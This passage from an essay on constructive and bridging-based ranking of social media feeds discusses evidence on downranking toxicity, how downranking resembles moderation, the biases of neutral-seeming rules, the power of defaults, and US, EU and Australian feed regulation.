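The most likely reason is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. A friend's angry post also tells people how the friend is doing, so those who never see it lose touch a little. The damage was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts by ordinary users than by celebrities and organisations. It was close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, which is built around topics.

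This surprising result comes from one fairly small study. The earlier experiment found no effect on well-being, but too few people answered its final survey for that to be conclusive. The rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did not measurably change well-being either. If the finding holds up, it counts against any strict filter on toxicity, including a ranker that pushes toxic posts so far down that nobody reaches them. The researchers suggest treating posts by friends more leniently than posts by influencers and institutions, or labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them.

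### Why a platform may settle in the middle

Toxicity brings a platform revenue from curious readers but loses it revenue from users and advertisers who leave. Suppose removing threats would cost a platform 1 unit of revenue and save 5, removing insults would cost 4 and save 3, and removing sarcasm would cost 6 and save 1. The platform would make the most money by removing only threats, even if most of its users would prefer fewer insults.

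Stricter rules do not remove the temptation to post content that nearly breaks them. In a 2018 note that Grüning and Katsaros cite, Mark Zuckerberg observed that wherever a platform sets the limit, engagement with a post tends to rise as it gets closer to that limit, even when people say afterwards that they disliked the post.

Advertisers may put less pressure on platforms to moderate than it seems. The average price of a thousand ad views on Twitter fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, when many companies worried about appearing beside hateful posts, but rose to $2.23 in 2024. A platform also pays the full cost of moderating while others share the benefit. Competitors gain some of its users' time, and people who have never used the platform benefit if fewer hate crimes follow.

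Drawing on behavioural economics, Jiménez Durán suggests that platforms profit by tolerating some toxicity and visibly punishing part of it. According to the Bocconi University article, people have a deep-rooted wish to see wrongdoers punished, so a platform might please them more by suspending a few offenders than by preventing the offence. Nobody has tested this directly.

### How much removal people want

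Surveys suggest that public demand for moderation depends on the harm. In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva and colleagues (2023) showed 2,564 Americans hypothetical cases of people who denied the Holocaust, climate change or an election result, or who spread false claims about vaccines. Most respondents chose to remove the posts. They were less willing to suspend the accounts, but more willing to do both when the consequences were severe or the person had done it before. The identity and party of the person posting made little difference. In all four cases, Republican respondents were less willing to act than Democrats or independents.

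Demand for moderation is weaker when speech is rude or hateful. *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* (Pradel et al., 2024) reports two experiments in which a total of almost 9,000 participants saw posts containing incivility, intolerance or violent threats. People wanted more action against the more severe posts, and their answers also depended on whom the post attacked, but overall demand for moderation was limited. One reason for the contrast may be that Kozyreva's participants read about the damage each falsehood had done, whereas people who see an insult aren't told what harm it caused.

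Support for removing the worst content extends beyond the United States. Theocharis and colleagues (2025), in *Content Warning*, surveyed people in ten countries and found that 79% wanted platforms to remove incitement to violence, compared with 63% in the United States. However, people who agree in principle that platforms should remove threats can still disagree about whether a particular heated post is one.

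### Harms that ranking can and cannot reach

Ranking could plausibly reduce the harms that grow with the size of the audience, such as those from lawful insults, exaggerated outrage and posts meant to provoke angry replies. The public is also least inclined to remove these posts, and moderators find them hardest to judge. Lawful hatred of a minority is a harder case, because downranking protects the wider audience but members of that minority may still find the post.

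Some posts can cause harm even if only one person reads them, so ranking them lower may not be enough. If someone threatens a politician in a comment, moving the comment to the bottom of the page hides it from bystanders, but the politician's staff may still read it and the commenter may still act on it. A scam that reaches a thousand people instead of a million can still empty a victim's bank account, and criminals can avoid the feed by buying advertisements or sending private messages. Meta removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone had reported them, and took down 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres.

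Images of child sexual abuse harm the child each time anyone shares them, however small the audience, and possessing them is a crime. In the last quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports of child exploitation to the US organisation that collects them. Over 2 million concerned photos and videos, and more than 660,000 concerned inappropriate contact with children, such as an adult asking a child for sexual images. Ranking such material lower is not enough. However well a platform ranks everything else, it needs moderators and detection software to find this material, remove it and preserve the evidence for the police.

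## Whether ranking avoids the problems of moderation

Ranking can do little about scams or threats, so the case for constructive ranking rests on lawful posts, where moderation is most disputed. Supporters believe that it offers a way out of that dispute. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Every feed already ranks posts, so a platform that changes its ranker isn't disturbing anything neutral.
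2. Ranking removes nothing. Authors can still publish, and anyone can still look up what they wrote.
3. A ranker that rewards approval from opposing groups takes no side between them.
4. Constructive ranking therefore reduces harm without censorship.

### No feed is neutral

Even a chronological feed involves choices. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer, gives an example in *Amplification and Its Discontents* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2021). If 50 accounts a person follows repost the same item, a strictly chronological feed shows it 50 times. Most readers would rather see it once, but then the platform has to decide whose repost to show and where to put it. Keller also expects a chronological feed to contain more posts that barely comply with the rules, because the platform could no longer rank them lower.

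Every feed ranks posts, but that doesn't make all rankers equally acceptable. A newspaper editor has to put something on the front page, and readers can still object if the editor chooses stories to change how they feel about their neighbours. Constructive rankers are also designed to change how people feel about each other, and some critics call this manipulation. Supporters can answer that engagement-based ranking affects people's attitudes too, and that platforms adopted it without asking anyone whether those effects were welcome. This is a fair answer to people who want to keep the present feeds, but platforms still have to justify the particular attitudes they want to encourage.

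### How downranking resembles removal

A post that stays online may still lose most of its readers. Keller reports that when Facebook tested demoting posts that fact-checkers had rated false, their views fell by 80% on average. *Do Not Recommend* (Gillespie, 2022) describes a similar policy at YouTube, which in 2019 began recommending fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. YouTube later said that Americans spent 70% less time watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. Outsiders can hardly check this figure, because YouTube decides which videos belong in the category.

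Gillespie argues that downranking is a form of moderation and avoids none of the problems of removal. Someone at the company still decides what is bad, may be biased, and may burden some groups more than others. Downranking is also harder to detect than removal, because a demoted post stays up and just seems unpopular. If an author's posts usually reach 10,000 people and today's reaches 2,000, the platform may have demoted it, but the post may also have been dull, or bigger news may have broken that morning. A post has no "normal" reach to compare with, so the author cannot show that the platform demoted it, let alone appeal.

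Platforms can benefit from this obscurity. Employees told Gillespie that downranking is politically safer than removal because conservative critics protest loudly when platforms remove posts. A platform can also keep earning money from people who seek out the demoted material.

Demoting a post still differs from removing it. People can go on linking to a demoted post, and a platform can reverse a mistake without restoring anything. The loss to authors also depends on whether the ranker promotes or demotes. In a feed with 35 places and 200 equally likely candidate posts, each post has a 17.5% chance of appearing. If the platform reserves five places for five constructive posts, the other 195 are left with 30 places, and their chance falls to 15.4%. If it instead shuts out five hostile posts, the chance for those five falls to zero. Promotion therefore spreads a small loss over many authors,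 none of whom the platform has judged to be at fault, while demotion concentrates the loss on a few, much as removal does.

The best evidence for constructive ranking is awkward for its supporters. The clearest reductions in partisan dislike came from experiments that pushed hostile posts down, which is the kind of constructive ranking that most resembles moderation.

It is less clear which groups reduced visibility harms most. The Reynolds Journalism Institute points to complaints by Black creators on TikTok and LGBTQ+ creators on Instagram that it affects them disproportionately. These complaints are plausible because toxicity classifiers misread some dialects and reclaimed slurs, but Gillespie concedes that the best evidence comes from surveys of people who suspect that a platform has demoted them. Gillespie adds that platforms could make more room for marginalised groups by demoting the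 abuse they receive and the voices that already dominate, but doubts that platforms will do so.

### What a neutral rule can favour

Diverse approval is neutral in the sense that every post would keep its score if the two camps swapped all their ratings. No employee has to decide whether the left or the right is correct about immigration, which is an advantage over relying on a moderator who does.

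But a rule can treat two camps alike and still help one of them. Suppose that each camp approves of 90% of its own side's thoughtful posts. Camp A also approves of 60% of camp B's thoughtful posts, while camp B approves of only 20% of camp A's. If the ranker multiplies approval across groups, as Polis does, a typical post scores as follows:

| Author | Approval from own camp | Approval from other camp | Score |
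|---|---|---|---|
| In camp A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| In camp B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

Camp B's posts score three times as high because its members approve of their opponents' posts less often. If people worked this out, each camp would have a reason to withhold approval. Nobody has measured how large such differences would be in a real feed. The same weakness affects questions of fact, as when raters could not agree on a correction about the ballots in Los Angeles. If half the raters believe a false claim, a rule that requires agreement will favor neither that claim nor the true one.

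The designers also choose which divide counts, and X's single axis leaves out the second one that Andreou and Sirivianos found.

Scoring the text of posts for constructiveness gives a company even more power than ranking them by diverse approval. Under diverse approval, the company chooses the raters and the formula, but the raters judge the posts. A company that scores text also decides whether anger at an injustice counts against a post, and a small change to its definition of constructiveness affects millions of posts without anyone outside noticing. A platform that can measure moral outrage in order to demote it could also promote it before an election, or a government could pressure the platform to treat criticism of officials as unconstructive.

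### The centre, the status quo and minorities

Bridging can promote fairly radical views, because a post needs approval from both sides and the two sides sometimes agree against the political centre. Socialists and libertarians, for example, might both applaud an attack on government surveillance that moderates find overheated. The common criticism that bridging favours the centre is therefore not quite right.

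It is harder to deny that such ranking favours the status quo. In the simplified Community Notes formula used earlier, with *μ* at 0.3 and no penalties, a claim that gets an average rating of 0.4 from each camp has an intercept of 0.10. It needs 0.70 from each to reach the threshold of 0.40. If support for a new idea grew slowly over 20 years, a ranker with this rule would start to promote the idea only after most people had accepted it. A feed would use the score to order posts rather than to block them, so it would favour the status quo less strongly.

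This matters most to minorities whose claims the majority rejects. In 1961 about six in ten Americans told Gallup they disapproved of the Freedom Riders, the activists who rode buses through the South to challenge racial segregation. A bridging ranker that rewarded approval from both segregationists and their opponents would have done little to promote the activists' demands. But a passenger's account of a beating might have moved people who disliked the protest, and the ranker would then have favoured that account over a slogan. This would have rewarded the activists for persuading people, but it would also have made their reach depend on the sympathy of people who were denying them their rights.

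Some theorists object to the goal as well as the method. The political philosopher Chantal Mouffe argues that democracy needs open conflict, and that appeals to consensus tend to hide who holds power. On this view, strikes and protests work by disturbing people who are comfortable, and a feed that ranks posts about them low protects those people. Some critics add that people should not try to bridge certain divides, such as the one between a persecuted group and those who deny its members equal rights.

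### Replies to these objections

Supporters of bridging answer that they always meant to make disagreement less destructive, not to end it, an aim peacebuilders call conflict transformation. Mouffe's position is closer to this than it first appears, since she distinguishes adversaries, who accept each other's right to argue, from enemies, who want to destroy each other. A ranker that reduced hatred without reducing disagreement would fit this distinction well.

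The reply states the goal well, but whether a ranker achieves it depends on the signal it uses. A score that marks posts down for threats and contempt but not for anger comes fairly close. A score that rewards warmth or favours uncontroversial subjects can hide the conflict that peacebuilders want to keep. Bridging within topics helps correct the bias towards uncontroversial subjects, but it doesn't help a minority whose posts both camps dislike, because those posts would rank last within their own topic too.

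Another reply is that platforms can publish their rules. Facebook has published a list of what it demotes, and Gillespie notes that Reddit has been fairly open about its "quarantines", which keep whole forums out of recommendations and search results for non-members. Published rules let outsiders argue about whether moral outrage should lower a post's score. But they also help authors game the score, and they don't show how a model applies a rule to a given post. For example, speakers of a minority dialect can't tell from a rule that rewards "respect" whether the model interprets their dialect correctly.

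Explanations to individual users could fill part of this gap, but most are aimed at readers rather than at people whose posts were ranked low. A button like MySky's "Why Am I Seeing This?" explains only posts that appeared in the reader's feed, and it tells an author nothing about why a post didn't appear. It would be more useful to tell authors how their post scored and which attributes lowered the score, and to let them ask a human to check it. X has taken a step in this direction by testing a tool that shows people the labels on their own posts.

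These measures would make constructive ranking more open than much of today's moderation, but it would still favor some values over others. Supporters would do better to defend those values than to claim that the ranking is neutral.

### Whether user choice settles the matter

Most of these objections are weaker if people choose a constructive feed for themselves. In *Moderation Is Different From Censorship* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander defines moderation as sparing people content they don't want to see, and censorship as a third party blocking a message that the sender wants to send and the receiver wants to get. He concludes that a platform could keep removing exactly what it removes now without censoring anyone, provided that people could switch on a "see banned posts" setting.

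By this test, a constructive ranker that users can turn off is not censorship. The test is less convincing in practice, because people can't ask for a post they have never heard of. If a single switch turns off the whole ranker, it brings back spam and insults along with any serious argument that scored badly. Most people will sensibly leave the ranker on, including many who would have welcomed the argument. Separate controls would help. Keller imagines settings that let people turn down political sniping and turn up poetry, or tell a platform to ignore whatever they clicked on late at night.

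Defaults are the larger difficulty. Imagine 100 users, of whom 40 prefer a constructive feed, 40 prefer an engagement-based one and 20 don't mind, and suppose only a quarter of those who dislike their default change it. If the platform starts everyone on the engagement feed, 10 people end up with the constructive one, compared with 90 if it starts everyone on the constructive feed. Users' preferences are the same in both cases, so whoever sets the default largely decides which feed people see. On X, only about a quarter of the participants in Gauthier's experiment had been using the chronological feed, although it was available to all of them.

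One user's choice of ranker also affects other people. Ovadya argued in the Belfer Center paper that letting users pick their own ranker would still reward those who seek to divide, because enough readers would pick feeds that favour them. Someone who picks a calm feed is still affected by politicians and journalists who write for angry feeds. Ovadya therefore wanted bridging to be the default, and proposed that the people affected decide what rankers reward, through what he called "platform democracy".

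Letting the public decide what counts as "constructive" would address the complaint that a few employees hold too much power. It would not protect a minority from a majority that defines the term to suit itself, so the process would need limits on what the majority may decide. A default ranking that users can easily opt out of, adopted after a public process and explained openly, is much easier to defend than one a company imposes in secret.

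### What people say they want

Surveys suggest that many people are unhappy with the present default. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reported in 2026 that 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones. But among the heaviest users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% chronological ones.

The lead of chronological feeds is smaller when preferences are weighted by time spent on social media instead of counted per person. If the heaviest users were a fifth of the public and accounted for 60% of all time on social media, the remaining users would have to favor chronological over algorithmic feeds by 48% to 21.5% to produce YouGov's totals. Weighting by time would then shrink the lead from 20 points to 7 (42% to 35%). The survey can't show why heavy users differ. People who like algorithmic feeds may spend more time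 on them, or a feed that holds attention well may turn people into heavy users.

Users' behaviour seems to conflict with the survey. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, reports that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that users claim to prefer a feed without an algorithm but engage less when they get one. The companies have an interest in saying so, but in the 2020 election experiments, people with a chronological feed did spend much less time on Facebook and Instagram.

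Spending less time on a platform doesn't prove that people were worse off. Keller compares clicks to buying gossip magazines at the checkout, which people do on impulse and many would not do if they stopped to think. That gives a platform a reason to ask users what they prefer on reflection, which respects their autonomy more than deciding for them what is healthy. Some evidence fits this view. Milli's participants slightly preferred the ranked feed overall but did not prefer its political tweets.

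Considered preferences do not necessarily favour bridging, however. Burton's participants found posts from the personalised engagement feed the most insightful, although that feed left them furthest apart. YouGov compared chronological feeds with algorithmic ones in general, so its respondents did not endorse a constructive ranker, which is itself an algorithm. Someone who chose "chronological" may distrust any company that reorders their feed, whatever its motives.

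### The law in the United States

American law gives companies great freedom to rank constructively but gives governments very little power to make them do it. Keller explains this limit on governments through *United States v. Playboy* (2000), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made cable operators limit access to sexual channels. The law did not ban the channels, but the Court called the difference between burdening speech and banning it "but a matter of degree". A law that ordered platforms to demote lawful insults would therefore face the same strict test as one that ordered them to delete those insults, even though demotion removes nothing.

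Keller also worries that companies that risk penalties for promoting the wrong posts will demote lawful ones to be safe, and that hardly anyone would notice the demotions. Companies similarly delete too much when a law makes them liable for what they host.

The Supreme Court addressed platforms' own First Amendment rights in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws that restricted how large platforms could moderate, and the Texas law covered reduced visibility as well as removal. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts for a fuller analysis. But the majority said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders posts under its own content standards, as Facebook does in its main feed. It added that a state may not interfere merely to get a better balance of views. The majority left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only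 to users' behaviour.

A ranker that favours reasoning and respect applies a content standard, so it probably has stronger legal protection than one that only predicts clicks. A platform could choose to adopt such a ranker, and a state that thought it biased would struggle to forbid it. For the same reason, a state would struggle to require it, because the state would be replacing the company's judgement about speech with its own. Keller thought in 2021 that even a law requiring chronological order would run into this problem.

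Governments have gentler options, such as funding research or using bridging in their own consultations, as Taiwan has. Keller considers privacy and competition laws the most promising, since they could give users more control over how platforms use their data and more rankers to choose from. Another option is a "circuit breaker", which limits how fast any post can spread, regardless of its content. It would slow hoaxes, but also breaking news such as the video of George Floyd's death.

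### The law in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, requires platforms to explain their ranking systems but mostly lets them choose which values those systems promote. Platforms must state in plain language the main factors behind their recommendations and any options for changing them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user.

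An unprofiled feed doesn't have to be chronological. According to The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized*, TikTok's unprofiled feed in Europe shows popular videos. Popularity is a measure of engagement, so users who reject profiling may still get a feed that rewards provocation. A platform could rank this feed by a constructiveness score instead, because the score depends on the text and is the same for every reader. The legality of ranking by diverse approval is less certain, because calculating it involves inferring raters' political views.

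The Act also treats some downranking as moderation. A platform that demotes a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms must give the author its reasons, just as it must when it removes a post, and reports of these decisions go into a public database. *Beyond Removal* (2025) uses that database to study how platforms reduce visibility, which outsiders could hardly do when Gillespie wrote. But the duty to give reasons covers enforcement, and a post can score low on constructiveness without breaking any rule. A rude but permitted post could therefore lose most of its readers without its author being notified.

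The Act comes closest to encouraging constructive ranking in its rule on systemic risks. The largest platforms must assess whether their services endanger public debate or elections, and must reduce the risks they find, which may mean changing their rankers. A platform could offer bridging as such a measure, but the Act does not require it.

### Australia's new law

Australia has gone further on defaults, though not as far as some headlines implied. In September 2026 the government announced a plan to make platforms ask new and existing users whether their default feed should include personalised recommendations or come from the accounts they follow. *My feed, My Way*, by Albanese and Wells, presented the plan as a way to give people control over their algorithms. Hutchinson described it as a switch to chronological defaults, but the government called it a "neutral choice" that is neither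 opt-in nor opt-out, according to FBC News' *Choice, not censorship* (2026).

The Greek Herald's *Chanel Contos calls for opt-in algorithms to protect young people online* describes Fix Our Feeds, a campaign that wanted to go further and switch recommendations off unless a user turns them on. Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, reported that most experts also favoured that approach. A prompt avoids the problem in the example of the 100 users, because nobody gets a feed by default. But platforms have a strong incentive to steer people towards recommendations, and could do so through the prompt's wording and design.

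Parliament passed the measure on 25 November 2026 as part of a wider Digital Duty of Care Act, which makes online services reduce foreseeable harms. Fines can reach 5% of a company's global revenue. Opposition leader Angus Taylor called the bill "a blank check for political censorship", and the US ambassador warned that vague definitions of harm would push platforms to censor lawful speech, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The censorship objection has some merit against the duty to prevent harm, for the reason Keller gives about cautious companies, but little against the choice of feed, which is left to each user.

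The effect on constructive ranking depends on rules that the communications minister has yet to make, and there is a 12-month transition. GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) notes that the government's description of the second option specifies which accounts the posts come from but not their order. A platform might therefore be able to put the most constructive posts from followed accounts first. If the rules require the newest posts first, people who reject personalised recommendations will get a feed that favours whoever posts most often, and only those who accept the recommendations will be able to have a constructive default.
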